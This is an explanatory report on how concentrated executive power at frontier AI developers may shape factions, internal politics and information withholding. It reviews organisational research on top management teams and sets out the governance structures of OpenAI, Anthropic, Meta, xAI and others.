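# How concentrated executive power shapes internal conflict and information sharing at AI developers

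## Who holds power at frontier AI developers and how it is measured

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Only a few exist, and founders still run most of them. How much one person can decide alone varies. At some companies a founder holds most of the votes, while at others the chief executive answers to a board appointed by a non-profit or a trust. Organisational researchers have long debated how such differences affect people who work under a powerful leader, a question that matters more than usual when those people must decide how fast to build something risky.

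One claim is that when a chief executive or founder dominates a company, the other executives cannot win arguments openly, so they form factions and work behind the scenes. People withhold information, partly because it is one of their few remaining sources of influence and partly because bad news may anger the leader. This infighting and secrecy would then worsen disputes over safety and speed.

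The proposed link between executive power and information sharing comes from organisational research. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois (1988), in *Politics of Strategic Decision Making in High-Velocity Environments*, built a theory of power, politics and performance from a study of eight microcomputer firms. The economists Adams, Almeida and Ferreira, in *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance*, later cited that study for the finding that less dominant chief executives are associated with "greater sharing of information and more consensus". Applying this finding to AI safety is an extension that evidence from microcomputer firms can support only by analogy.

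The main rival claim is that central authority settles conflict. If everyone knows who will decide, lobbying has less to offer and the losers can get on with their work. A company with several strong executives can deadlock, and deadlock breeds factions too. (There is also a nuisance for both sides, which is that causation may run backwards. A board that is tired of a feud may hand more power to the chief executive, or the losing side may leave. An observer who arrives afterwards finds a dominant leader and a history of conflict, and may easily mistake the effect for the cause.)

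### The companies and the basic terms

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory under Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others and later became a for-profit corporation (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI makes move to go public one week after rival Anthropic*). Seven people who left OpenAI in 2020 founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and has Dario Amodei as its chief executive. Demis Hassabis leads Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory he co-founded, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, trains its own models under its founder, Mark Zuckerberg. Musk's laboratory, xAI, makes the Grok models and now belongs to his rocket company, SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence, a much smaller company, in 2024. Thinking Machines Lab, also small, is Mira Murati's company;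 she was formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer.

A company's board of directors has legal authority over its managers. The board appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, and it approves the largest decisions. Shareholders normally elect the directors. The chief executive runs the company day to day. The top management team consists of the chief executive and the executives who report directly to that person.

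Executive power is concentrated when one executive can settle most major decisions against the wishes of the other executives. It is decentralised when several executives have real influence over major decisions and usually decide in their own areas, though the chief executive may still settle deadlocks. Most companies fall somewhere between the two. This definition of concentrated power is close to that of Adams and colleagues, who describe a powerful chief executive as one who can *consistently* influence key decisions despite potential opposition from other executives. The influence must be consistent because anyone can get their way once by luck.

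This report also defines the supposed effects of concentrated power. Conflict is disagreement about goals, decisions or people, whether open or hidden. Politics is narrower and covers the often covert acts executives use to gain influence over a decision, such as forming private alliances, controlling the agenda and withholding information. A coalition is two or more executives who regularly support one another behind the scenes. Withholding is deliberately not passing on information that another person needs for a decision, and it is usually called silence when subordinates do this with concerns or bad news. Compartmentalisation limits information to named people for security, under a stated rule, so keeping most staff away from the files of a developer's best model is not in itself politics. A safety-versus-speed dispute is a disagreement over whether to delay, restrict or spend less on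 a model or product because of its risks.

### Finkelstein's four sources of power

Most attempts to measure executives' power go back to the management scholar Sydney Finkelstein. His *Power in Top Management Teams* (1992) used data on 1,763 top managers at 102 American firms in three industries from 1978 to 1982. Finkelstein defined power as the capacity of individuals to exert their will, and argued that managers gain it when they can cope with uncertainty on the company's behalf. The uncertainty may come from colleagues and directors, from customers and competitors, or from investors and governments. He distinguished four sources of power and gave each a set of countable indicators.

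Structural power is the authority that comes with a position. Finkelstein measured it by the share of the team with higher titles than the manager, the manager's cash pay relative to colleagues', and the number of titles the manager held.

Managers have ownership power when they hold shares or have ties to the founder. The indicators were the shares held by the manager and immediate family, the shares held by the extended family, and whether the manager was a founder or a founder's relative. Being a founder or a founder's relative counts even without a large holding, since founders tend to have long relationships with their boards.

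Expertise is the ability to deal with whatever the company most depends on. To measure it, Finkelstein worked out what each firm's environment demanded and checked whether the manager had a background in it. He also counted the functions in which the manager had worked and the posts the manager had held at the firm.

Prestige is a manager's standing among outsiders. A manager with friends on other boards hears things early and looks well connected. To measure prestige, Finkelstein counted the manager's seats on corporate and non-profit boards, averaged the stock ratings of the companies where the manager was an outside director, and scored education at elite institutions.

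These indicators have the great merit that a researcher can collect them without being in the room. How much do they capture? Ke, Mao and colleagues (2019), in *Top Management Team Power in China*, found an unusual way to check. Chinese listed companies mostly do not list their executives alphabetically in annual reports, and Ke and colleagues argued that the order reflects rank as insiders see it. Across 2,553 firms between 2005 and 2013, they tested how well Finkelstein's four sources, with political ties, seniority and gender added, accounted for an executive's place in the list. Position alone explained 44.6% of the variation within a firm. All seven together explained 49.5%. So the formal post does most of the work, and half of the ranking remains unexplained even so. (These figures leave out the chairman and the chief executive, whom companies always list first. With those two included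 the share rises to 70.6%.)

Ke and colleagues also point out that nobody knows how to weigh the sources of power against one another, and that collecting more data would not solve this. For example, it is unclear whether a Nobel prize should count for more than 5% of the shares. A researcher who adds up the indicators is choosing weights without justifying them.

Adams and colleagues measured chief executives' power with three yes-or-no tests: whether the chief executive is a founder, whether they are the only manager on the board, and whether they chair the board while also being president or while the firm has no president or chief operating officer. They applied the tests to 336 large American firms between 1992 and 1999 and found that stock returns varied more where chief executives were more powerful. They suggest that a powerful leader need not compromise, which makes both very good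 and very bad decisions more likely. The study did not directly observe factions or secrecy.

The tests give odd results when applied to AI developers. Anthropic's Dario Amodei passes the first and fails the other two because his sister Daniela is president and chairs the board, which seems reasonable. But Zuckerberg failed the test of titles in 2025 because Meta had a chief operating officer, even though he could outvote all other Meta shareholders combined. The tests were designed for the Fortune 500 of the 1990s, so they were bound to fit companies like these poorly. *CEO Power*, a review in the *Journal of Management*, criticises the whole field for paying too little attention to how changes in corporate governance have affected chief executives' power.

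### The right to decide and control over the decision

A second tradition, in economics, starts from the difference between the right to decide, or formal authority, and effective control over decisions, or real authority (Aghion and Tirole, 1997, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*). Unequal information can give a subordinate real authority. The superior can always reverse the subordinate's choice, but will refrain if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly similar things.

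Their model has one superior and one subordinate, who must choose among several projects that look identical at first. Some of the projects are bad enough that nobody would pick one blindly. The superior learns what every project is worth with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. Each pays for the learning in effort, at costs g_P(E) and g_A(e), which climb ever more steeply. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior, and the subordinate's favourite is worth b to the subordinate. Two numbers between 0 and 1 describe how well their interests match: the superior can expect α·B if the subordinate's favourite goes ahead, and the subordinate can expect β·b from the superior's favourite. When the superior has formal authority, the payoffs are:

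- superior: E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g_P(E)
- subordinate: E·β·b + (1 − E)·e·b − g_A(e)

The first term in each line covers the case in which the superior is informed and picks the option they prefer. The second covers the case in which only the subordinate is informed, and the superior approves whatever the subordinate proposes for fear of picking something worse. If neither is informed, they do nothing.

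Suppose, for illustration, that a busy chief executive has E = 0.2 and a head of research has e = 0.8. The chief executive always has the legal right to decide, but their own choice prevails 20% of the time. The head of research's choice prevails 64% of the time, and no project goes ahead in the remaining 16%.

A superior might give a subordinate the formal right to decide in order to encourage initiative. If the superior keeps that right, a little more effort gains the subordinate (1 − E)·b, since the effort is wasted whenever the superior is informed. If the subordinate has the right, the gain is (1 − β·E)·b, which for the same E is larger whenever β is below 1. Leaders who look into everything therefore keep control but get less work out of the people who might have found something better. Aghion and Tirole list several conditions that give subordinates more real authority even when the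 superior keeps the formal right, including overload, urgent decisions, and a superior's reputation for not meddling in small matters. By this reasoning, Musk, who runs Tesla as well as SpaceX, should leave subordinates a good deal of real authority because he lacks time, though evidence is needed to determine whether this happens at xAI.

The model also bears on the dispute between the causal claim and its rival. Formal authority may reduce communication when the superior's and subordinate's goals are far enough apart, because the subordinate fears what a well-informed superior will do, but it may encourage communication when their goals are close. Both claims can therefore be true, of different companies or of the same company before and after a falling-out over safety. This is only theory, however, and the model has a single subordinate, so it doesn't cover coalitions among subordinates.

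### Who has legal control

Anthropic's arrangements are on public record in unusual detail because the company sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes two separate centres of control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to be an independent body of trustees with no financial stake, generally elects and removes a majority of the directors. A single special share, held by a company that the seven co-founders own, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*, the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive directly and would have to act through the directors it elects. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the writer Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the arrangements as allowing the founders and employees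 together to overrule the trust.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, likens this structure to earlier forms of founder control. The comparison holds for outside investors, since the co-founders own only about 10% of the company (The Paypers, *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*, 2026) but have a majority of the general votes. It does not hold among the founders, who each have one vote on how to use the special share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, and whose personal holdings are almost equal, from about 241 million shares for Daniela Amodei to 245 million for Dario Amodei. The chief executive needs the votes of three of the other six for a majority. One of the six is his sister, who will also sit on the board committee that nominates directors, under an exemption that KSL's *Who controls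 powerful AI?* describes. Finkelstein would have counted the family tie as a source of power, though it does not mean the siblings always vote together.

SpaceX's stock-market listing concentrated power with Musk, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, which contrasts SpaceX with Anthropic.

The public record on OpenAI is thinner. The company filed a draft prospectus in June 2026, but Mint's *After Anthropic, OpenAI files for IPO that could top $1 trillion* explains that such a filing is confidential. The public information dates mainly from the reorganisation of October 2025, which left a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, with the right to appoint and replace the operating company's directors. After the reorganisation, the Foundation held roughly a quarter of the stock and Microsoft held slightly more. Altman received none. Safe Superintelligence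 and Thinking Machines are private and publish no such documents.

| Developer and leader | Who can remove the leader | Who holds the votes | Main sources of the leader's power | Kind and date of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sam Altman | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation appoints | The Foundation, for electing directors | Position, prestige, status as a founder; hardly any shares | Company announcements, October 2025 |
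| Anthropic: Dario Amodei | The board, a majority of which the trust elects | Seven co-founders jointly, 50.1% on general matters | Position, expertise, prestige; ownership shared with six others | Registration statement, October 2026 |
| Google DeepMind: Demis Hassabis | Alphabet's chief executive and board | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, Google's founders, just over half of Alphabet's votes | Expertise, prestige, position within the laboratory | Alphabet's filings, 2025 |
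| Meta: Mark Zuckerberg | The board in law, but Zuckerberg's votes elect the board | Zuckerberg, about 61% | Ownership, position | Meta's filings, 2025 |
| xAI within SpaceX: Elon Musk | Hardly anyone against Musk's will | Control concentrated with Musk | Ownership, position, prestige | Press report on SpaceX's listing, 2026 |
| Safe Superintelligence: Ilya Sutskever | The board; its voting rules are not public | Not public | Expertise, prestige, status as a founder | Public statements, 2025 |
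| Thinking Machines: Mira Murati | The board, on which Murati reportedly has the deciding vote | Not public | Position, expertise, status as a founder | Press reports, 2025 |

The column on sources of power is a judgement, since nobody has published Finkelstein's scores for these seven people. Expertise is the most debatable entry. Hassabis and Sutskever have clear claims to it, because Hassabis shared a Nobel prize for work on predicting protein structures and Sutskever co-wrote some of the field's foundational papers. Altman's skill at raising money and recruiting staff might also count as expertise if AI developers depend most on money and staff. Finkelstein's method seems to support counting it, because the method starts with what the environment demands.

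### Two cases that votes get wrong

Counting votes alone would be a simpler way to measure power. Vote counts are exact, public at listed companies, and decisive if a dispute reaches a formal vote.

Measuring power by votes and shares understates Sam Altman's influence at OpenAI. It would have put him near the bottom of the scale in November 2023, when the board used its legal right to dismiss him as chief executive. He returned within days, backed by most of the staff and the main investors. The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC* (2026) still lists the episode among the company's governance concerns. The board had formal authority over who ran the company, a central decision for any board, but it lacked real authority because people the company could not do without would have left with Altman.

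The episode shows only that Altman could survive a dismissal. Concentrated executive power means settling most major decisions against the wishes of the other executives, and a leader who is impossible to remove might still regularly lose arguments about budgets or release dates. Surviving a dismissal probably makes it easier to overrule other executives, since those who have watched a board fail will hesitate to challenge the leader themselves, but this is an inference that needs its own evidence.

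Zuckerberg, by contrast, has controlled a majority of the votes since before Meta listed in 2012, so by votes alone, power at the company has been extremely concentrated throughout. Yet for years he left fundamental AI research largely to Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who joined in 2013 to set up the company's laboratory, and to the managers who ran it afterwards. In 2025, Zuckerberg personally recruited researchers and created a new group to pursue superintelligence. His real authority over research grew a great deal while his share of the votes hardly changed, so a study that used votes to explain conflict among Meta's researchers could not have detected the shift.

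Counting votes seems to be a fair measure of Zuckerberg's power over acquisitions and budgets, because he could have stepped in at any time during those years, and power counts even when it isn't used. For research, it is a partial measure at best. Overruling a laboratory's choice of method takes knowledge as well as a title, and in Aghion and Tirole's model an uninformed superior approves a proposal because the alternative is to guess. Zuckerberg could have replaced the researchers or cut their funding, but choosing the right work for them would have taken time that he spent on other things.

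A better measure would record who prevailed, and how often, in decisions on which executives are known to have disagreed. This is close to what Adams and colleagues mean by power, and legal control could then be used to check how secure the winner is. But if the causal claim is right, executives under the most dominant leaders stop objecting openly, so the companies with the most concentrated power would have the fewest recorded disagreements to count. An absence of open disputes may mean that a chief executive has settled them or that nobody dares to start one, and researchers can tell which only with testimony from inside the company.

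## Whether dominant chief executives create factions: the evidence from top teams

In 1984 and 1985, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois collected this kind of inside testimony at eight microcomputer firms in the San Francisco Bay Area. Management researchers still cite their work for the idea that a dominant chief executive makes other executives political, and much of the case for that causal claim depends on it.

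Eisenhardt and Bourgeois's argument depends on distinguishing conflict from politics. Executives can disagree without resorting to politics by arguing openly, with everyone present and the facts available to all. They give the Cuban missile crisis as an example of heavy conflict with little politics, because the American officials who disagreed about what to do mostly said so in group meetings.

In the eight firms, politics seemed to be more common where one person decided than where power was shared. Many theorists had treated conflict as the root of politics. Several had also expected politics to increase where power is shared, since people of roughly equal power need allies to get anything through, and to fade where one person decides. That expectation is close to the rival claim that central authority settles disputes.

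### How the study worked

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois approached 12 firms and gained access to eight, all privately held, with 50 to 500 employees. Technology and competitors in the industry were changing so fast that information was often wrong or obsolete. This is probably the best reason to think the results might carry over to AI developers, although those are much larger.

At each firm, the researchers asked the chief executive to name two or three recent or current major decisions, and picked a high-stakes one that involved as many departments as possible. They then interviewed every member of the eight top management teams, 52 people in all, usually for about 90 minutes each. Two investigators attended each interview, one to ask questions and one to take notes. They asked about facts and events, as a lawyer would in court ("When did this first become an issue?"), and combined the answers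 into a timeline of the decision. The executives mostly agreed on what had happened, and when they disagreed, it was usually about one another's motives. The researchers included a personal trait in an executive's profile only if more than one colleague mentioned it. At a firm named Alpha, three of the chief executive's four colleagues called him impatient, so that went into his profile, but a single colleague's remark about his large ego did not.

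In a questionnaire, executives rated each manager's influence over the firm's main areas of decision from 0 to 10. A manager's power score is the average of their colleagues' ratings. Executives also rated how often, from 0 (never) to 10 (constantly), they had to join forces with each colleague to push a proposal through or get a view heard. The average of these answers is the team's alliance score. The researchers measured conflict by combining the spread of opinion about the firm's goals and priorities with how often executives openly disagreed.

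| Firm | Chief executive's power | Gap to next executive | Alliance score | Conflict rank (1 = most) | Stable coalitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.6 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 3 | 3 |
| Alpha | 9.6 | 3.8 | 4.5 | 6 | 2 |
| Cowboy | 9.1 | 3.1 | 5.2 | 2 | 2 |
| Neutron | 9.1 | 2.3 | 4.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Omicron | 8.4 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 8 | 1 |
| Promise | 8.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 7 | 0 |
| Forefront | 8.3 | 1.2 | 4.4 | 4 | 0 |
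| Zap | 7.5 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 1 | 0 |

The firms' names are pseudonyms. The four with the widest power gaps also had the most alliances, and only at those four did interviews reveal private lobbying, controlled agendas and withheld information. From this, Eisenhardt and Bourgeois drew their main proposition, that politics in a top management team increases as power is centralised in the chief executive. Teams with more conflict also tended to form more alliances, though this correlation (about 0.43) is weaker than the one with the power gap. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois accept that conflict contributes to politics. Neutron's decision, for example, involved less politics than Alpha's or First's partly because it was less controversial. But Zap ranks first for conflict and second from the bottom for alliances, and Forefront's executives also argued a great deal without resorting to politics. Eisenhardt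 and Bourgeois therefore made a second proposition, that conflict leads to politics only when power is centralised.

### Alpha, First and Zap

Alpha, the smallest firm, had to decide whether to develop a product compatible with IBM's computers. Its president readily told Eisenhardt and Bourgeois that he alone had decided to develop it, over the objections of everyone else on the team. He also collected a lot of information and shared it in pieces, in one-on-one meetings, so that each vice-president knew something different. The vice-presidents responded by meeting without him to pool their information, in what they called "outlaw" meetings. They then gave him a list of what they needed and got some of it, including regular staff meetings.

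These meetings count as politics because they took place behind the president's back. But their purpose was to share information, and they worked. At Alpha, then, a secret grouping of executives was partly a cure for the leader's withholding, which complicates the causal claim, since it tends to treat factions and secrecy as two symptoms of the same illness. (The vice-presidents were not blameless. The heads of sales and of research and development kept information from each other while competing for rank, and new products depended on those two departments talking.)

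At First, the dominant figure was the chairman, of whom one executive said, "When Geoff makes a decision, it's like God." He wanted to change the company's name. The vice-presidents thought he had dropped the idea, but he kept considering it privately for over a year and raised it again only three weeks before the final decision. Several of them lobbied the president, who ranked between them and the chairman, to change or delay the decision. The head of marketing had outside consultants present the case to the chairman because he expected to be called a foot-dragger if he did it himself. People at AI developers have also gone around a leader to someone the leader has to listen to, as Ilya Sutskever did in 2023 when he sent a memo about Altman to some of OpenAI's directors.

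Zap had the most conflict of the eight firms but hardly any politics. Its head of marketing said, "We scream a lot, laugh, and then resolve the issue." When Zap needed money, the whole team discussed whether to sell shares to the public or form an alliance with another company. Some executives wanted the public offering, but the president chose the alliance. The head of engineering still thought this was wrong but saw no point in lobbying, since everyone knew his position. The head of manufacturing, who stood to make a great deal from a public offering, was satisfied to have raised the option.

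Forefront was similar, with arguments that its executives called abusive. They disagreed over whether to choose a modest product that could go on sale quickly or a more innovative one that would take longer. This is the closest the study comes to a dispute over speed, though nobody's safety was at stake. The team settled it in one intense meeting.

The less political firms, such as Zap and Forefront, still had somebody in charge. They usually tried to reach agreement in open discussion and, if that failed, let the chief executive decide, often together with the vice-president concerned. One vice-president at Promise called this "consensus with qualification". Even Zap's president scored 7.5 out of 10 for power, but he differed from more dominant chief executives in having a colleague who scored nearly as high. The study therefore compares strong chief executives who have strong colleagues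 with those who do not, and its findings are compatible with the idea that somebody must be able to break a tie.

Alpha ranked low for conflict even though the entire team opposed the president's decision. This may be partly because one of the three measures counts only open disagreement. Executives who had stopped objecting in front of the president would score low on it, however unhappy they were.

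Eisenhardt and Bourgeois suggest that a dominant chief executive turns disagreement into politics because the other executives compete for that person's time and attention, so one executive's gain becomes another's loss. In their account, executives who share power see a major decision as a common problem, because they will all suffer if the firm gets it wrong. The argument is limited to decisions in which everyone can gain, such as the choice of a strategy. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois contrast these with budget allocation, where earlier researchers had found politics. At AI developers, dividing scarce computing power among research groups looks more like budget allocation, so it could produce politics even at a company run like Zap.

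### Stable and temporary coalitions

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois counted executives as a stable coalition if they allied with one another at an average frequency of at least 7 out of 10. All of the executives at First belonged to a stable coalition, as did 80% of those at Alpha and 85% of those at Cowboy.

Opinions had little to do with which executives became allies. First's heads of sales and marketing had adjoining offices in a building about a mile from everyone else. Its heads of finance and manufacturing were school friends and at least 15 years younger than the rest of the team. At Alpha, the partners in each coalition had joined the firm at the same time. Executives went to the same allies on every issue, and gave up or carried on alone when those allies disagreed or were busy.

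As a result, executives who agreed on an issue did not always cooperate. First's heads of marketing and finance both opposed the change of name but never joined forces. One regarded it as a marketing matter, and the other assumed that they would disagree as usual. At Alpha, the heads of research and sales both opposed the IBM-compatible product, but the head of research believed that the head of sales favoured it. If AI developers are similar, executives on the same side of a safety-versus-speed dispute may fail to cooperate, and a group that outsiders call the safety faction may owe as much to old friendships as to shared views. This is speculation, but it is a reason to check who worked with whom before inferring a faction from a list of opinions.

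Shared backgrounds alone did not produce coalitions. Many of Promise's executives had worked together at another firm, and Zap had age gaps of 15 to 20 years, yet neither had a stable coalition. Coalitions also took time to form and to dissolve. Neutron's president had arrived six months earlier, and five of its six executives had been there for less than a year. The team was already political but had just one stable coalition. Omicron had recently replaced a domineering chief executive with an easygoing one. Its executives reported that politics was fading, but an alliance among co-founders remained.

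Liu, Jarrett and Maitlis (2022), in *Top Management Team Constellations and Their Implications for Strategic Decision Making*, found more fluid coalitions. They filmed two top teams' meetings for three months each, one at a Canadian computer-game maker with about 400 employees and the other at an international business-services company with about 28,000. They coded how the chief executive and the other members tried to influence one another, including their gestures and posture, in discussions of 20 strategic issues.

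In five of the 20 discussions, everyone agreed from the start. In four, the chief executive undermined a lone opponent, who found no support and withdrew. In five, the chief executive stayed out of an argument between two members and then postponed the decision. Members formed coalitions in the remaining six. Three of these ended with the chief executive accepting the team's view, and the other three turned into fights that produced no consensus. At the business-services company, for example, the chief executive doubted the case for investing in a data system until the head of the eastern region, the finance chief and others built on one another's arguments for it. Members could therefore prevail over a chief executive by forming even a temporary coalition, but tended to lose when they stood alone.

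Liu and colleagues contrast this with the stable coalitions that Eisenhardt and Bourgeois reported in 1988, but the two studies may have observed different things. A camera in a meeting room records alliances that people form in front of the chief executive, which is closer to open argument than to politics. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois asked people whom they usually teamed up with, in or out of the room. In the case of the data system, the regional head opened by mentioning an earlier conversation with the finance chief, which the cameras had not recorded. Liu and colleagues also did not compare more and less powerful chief executives, so their work provides evidence about the shape of coalitions but very little about whether dominance causes them.

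Still, the films show that the same team could be cooperative on one issue and hostile on the next, sometimes within a single meeting. One bitter quarrel at an AI developer, however well documented, is therefore poor evidence that its executives are permanently divided.

### What eight firms can show

Across the eight firms, the gap between the chief executive and the next executive correlates with the alliance score at about 0.75, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The 95% interval runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.95, so the link could be anything from barely noticeable to nearly perfect, though a link of exactly zero would be surprising. The correlation stays between 0.69 and 0.85 whichever firm is left out, so no single firm accounts for the result. The chief executive's own power score correlates less strongly with the alliance score, at about 0.58, and the interval includes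 zero. A chief executive's lead over colleagues may therefore matter more than their power as such, but eight firms are too few to tell 0.58 from 0.75.

The interval also makes the evidence look a little better than it is. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois developed their hypothesis from the data by comparing the firms in pairs, looking for patterns, and repeatedly checking their propositions against the data and revising them. This is a sensible way to arrive at a theory, but the theory will naturally fit the data it came from. The same executives rated both power and alliances, and people who are fed up with an overbearing boss may exaggerate both.

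Another weakness is that the question about alliances did not mention secrecy. Alpha, with its outlaw meetings, scored 4.5, and Forefront, whose executives aired all their disagreements openly, scored 4.4. The difference in secrecy between the two firms is visible only in the interviews.

Even a single firm, Zap, is enough to refute the rule that serious conflict always leads to politics. Close study of a few cases can also reveal the steps in between. At Alpha, one can follow the sequence from a president who hands out information in pieces, to vice-presidents who feel uninformed, to meetings without him. But eight firms are too few to estimate reliably how strong the effect is or how common it is elsewhere. Eisenhardt (2021), in *What is the Eisenhardt Method really*, recalls that the project was supposed to be a quantitative study of 90 companies but turned into a close look at 12. If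 90 companies had shown the same correlation of 0.75, the confidence interval would have run from about 0.64 to 0.83.

Eisenhardt and Bourgeois acknowledge that earlier research had found plenty of politics in universities, where power is unusually dispersed. They suggest that extreme decentralisation may frustrate people in the same way as extreme centralisation, because nobody can get anything done without allies. If so, politics would be lowest somewhere in the middle. They could not test this because their sample contained no firm with a weak chief executive.

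The second complication is that failing firms may centralise power. Neutron was already weak when it hired a new president to take charge. This undermines the claim that politics causes poor performance more than the claim that centralisation causes politics, because the president centralised power before the team became political.

Omicron is the best evidence on cause and effect because the firm went from a dominant chief executive to one who shared power. Its executives said politics declined afterwards. But they were looking back from a few months into the new chief executive's tenure, when people are often hopeful, and nobody had surveyed them under the old one. A change of leader also alters much besides the distribution of power, including the chief executive's personality.

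### Larger samples

*Political Behavior Does Not (always) Undermine Strategic Decision-Making* (Shepherd, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2019) comes closest to a direct test with a larger sample, although its main purpose was different. It covers 117 strategic decisions, each from a different British firm with 50 to 500 employees. At each firm, one senior manager described how the decision came about, and a second rated how well it turned out. The first manager also reported who had made the decision, on a four-point scale from the chief executive alone to the entire team as a group, and answered six questions about politics, such as whether executives had hidden or distorted information.

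If dominance causes politics, there should be less politics when more of the team helps make a decision. The correlation between the two was −0.06, in the predicted direction but indistinguishable from zero. With 117 decisions, the 95% interval is about −0.24 to 0.12, so any link in this sample is far weaker than the one among the microcomputer firms.

This weakens the causal claim less than it seems to, because the measures are poorly suited to testing it. They concern a single decision, and a chief executive who settles one matter alone may defer to colleagues on most others. More importantly, 59% of the managers who described the politics were chief executives, who are badly placed to report on meetings to which they were not invited. If the causal claim is right, the most dominant leaders would also hear the least about what their colleagues are doing, which would shrink the correlation.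 The average score for politics was only 2.4 on a scale of 1 to 7, which could mean either that British firms have little politics or that their chief executives are unaware of it. But the causal claim is still weak if it survives only because nobody has measured it properly.

Politics was much more closely related to teamwork than to power. Shepherd and colleagues asked whether executives helped one another with their workload, understood one another's problems and exchanged good ideas. Teams that scored high on these questions were considerably less political, with a correlation of −0.47, but hardly more likely to share power. Good teamwork may reduce politics, or politics may damage teamwork.

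More recent work has tested other causes of politics in top teams. In *Playing Politics*, Lou, Shepherd and colleagues (2025) surveyed executives about 109 acquisitions by British companies. They measured how much top team members differed in their beliefs about the company's goals and how to reach them, and how strong a bond the members felt, but not how concentrated power was. Teams with more diverse beliefs were more political (a standardised effect of 0.30) and close-knit teams were less so (−0.32), although the direct effect of close bonds disappeared in a further check for reverse causation. Close bonds reduced politics less when beliefs differed widely.

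This finding is hard to reconcile with the claim that conflict leads to politics only under centralised power. Differing beliefs may be enough to cause politics by themselves. If so, AI developers would have political top teams under any structure, because their executives disagree about matters as basic as how dangerous the product is. Alternatively, the effect may have come entirely from companies in the sample with dominant chief executives. To find out, researchers would have to measure both beliefs and power in the same teams.

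*Playing Politics* also notes that few researchers have examined what causes politics, and that one earlier attempt, by Papadakis and Barwise in 2002, found no characteristic of the top team that influenced it. Lou and colleagues take it as established that centralised power is a key cause, citing Bourgeois and Eisenhardt's 1988 work on microcomputer firms. That work is thus still used to support a general belief that the larger studies discussed here either did not test or did not clearly confirm.

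### Whether politics and hierarchy do harm

The last of the 1988 propositions is that firms with more politics perform worse. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois give two reasons. Politics takes up time, as when First's head of marketing arranged presentations by consultants while the firm's distributors drifted into a price war. It also blocks information, so executives misjudge one another's views and departments fail to coordinate. Neutron went bankrupt, and Cowboy ran out of money and closed. Zap and Forefront grew quickly and went public. Omicron raised its sales by 50% and became profitable in the year after the study.

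The link between politics and poor performance is less clear in the middle of the group. The firm called First was one of the most political, yet it made a modest profit. Promise had no visible politics and lost nearly 13 times its sales in 1984. Eisenhardt and Bourgeois counted it as promising because it was very young and had good backing from investors, but its president rated its performance at 6 out of 10, and First's rating was 7. Success could also reduce politics, because executives at a fast-growing company have more to share out and less time to scheme. Several executives at Zap said they barely managed to get to their meetings.

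The British decisions give firmer evidence that politics does harm. Shepherd and colleagues found that more politics went with lower decision quality, with a standardised effect of −0.26. A decision with one standard deviation more politics than another turned out, on average, about a quarter of a standard deviation worse. One manager reported the politics and a different one judged the outcome, so the link could not have come from a single pessimistic manager rating both badly.

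Politics did less damage to decision quality where power was shared, and it had no detectable effect once most or all of the team took part in the decision. But when Shepherd and colleagues also accounted for teamwork, the protective effect of shared power fell from 0.19 to a statistically insignificant 0.08. This effect also differs from the one in the causal claim, because shared power might help a team withstand politics without making politics any rarer.

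Two other studies of concentrated power did not measure politics among executives, and they point in opposite directions. Smith, Houghton and colleagues (2006), in *Power Relationships Among Top Managers*, surveyed top managers at 51 hospitals and found that more unequal power went with better performance. Strong results were most likely when two executives with different professional backgrounds held most of the power between them. This counts against equality as the ideal, but it doesn't support one-person rule, because none of the 51 teams had the structure the causal claim describes, a dominant chief executive surrounded by powerless colleagues. A powerful pair with different outlooks may be closer to Zap, where the president had a near equal, than to First.

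Greer, de Jong and colleagues (2018), in *Why and when hierarchy impacts team effectiveness*, combined 54 earlier studies covering 13,914 teams of many kinds. More hierarchical teams performed slightly worse (a correlation of −0.08) and were slightly less viable, which roughly means less able to go on working together (−0.11). They attributed the harm to conditions that make conflict more likely, and did not find the gains in coordination they had predicted. The effect on performance is tiny, as a correlation of −0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the differences between teams. Most teams are also very unlike a group of executives who each run a department and may want the top job.

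Greer and colleagues had miscategorised the hierarchy in one study. After they later corrected this, their result that hierarchy does more harm in teams with unstable membership was no longer statistically significant. The overall effects stand, as does the finding that hierarchy is more harmful when the ranking itself can change, presumably because people then have something to fight over. If that holds for executives, a founder nobody can remove, such as Zuckerberg, might provoke less manoeuvring than an equally domineering chief executive whose position can be challenged.

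## Why leaders hold back information from directors, executives and staff

Leaders have different reasons for withholding information from directors, executives and staff. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, fellow executives can organise against one, and staff can take what they know to a rival company or a newspaper. The same leader may therefore tell the other executives nearly everything and the board very little, or the reverse.

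### Directors who advise and monitor

Directors both advise the chief executive and monitor them on the owners' behalf. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) analyzes how this double role affects a chief executive's willingness to share information.

The chief executive in their model knows things about the company that the directors don't, and wants somewhat different projects from the shareholders. Sharing that information with the directors gets the chief executive better advice. But directors who know more also monitor more closely and are more likely to impose a project of their own. The chief executive can't get the advice without the monitoring, because both depend on the same facts. An independent board monitors more strictly, so the chief executive has more to lose by informing it.

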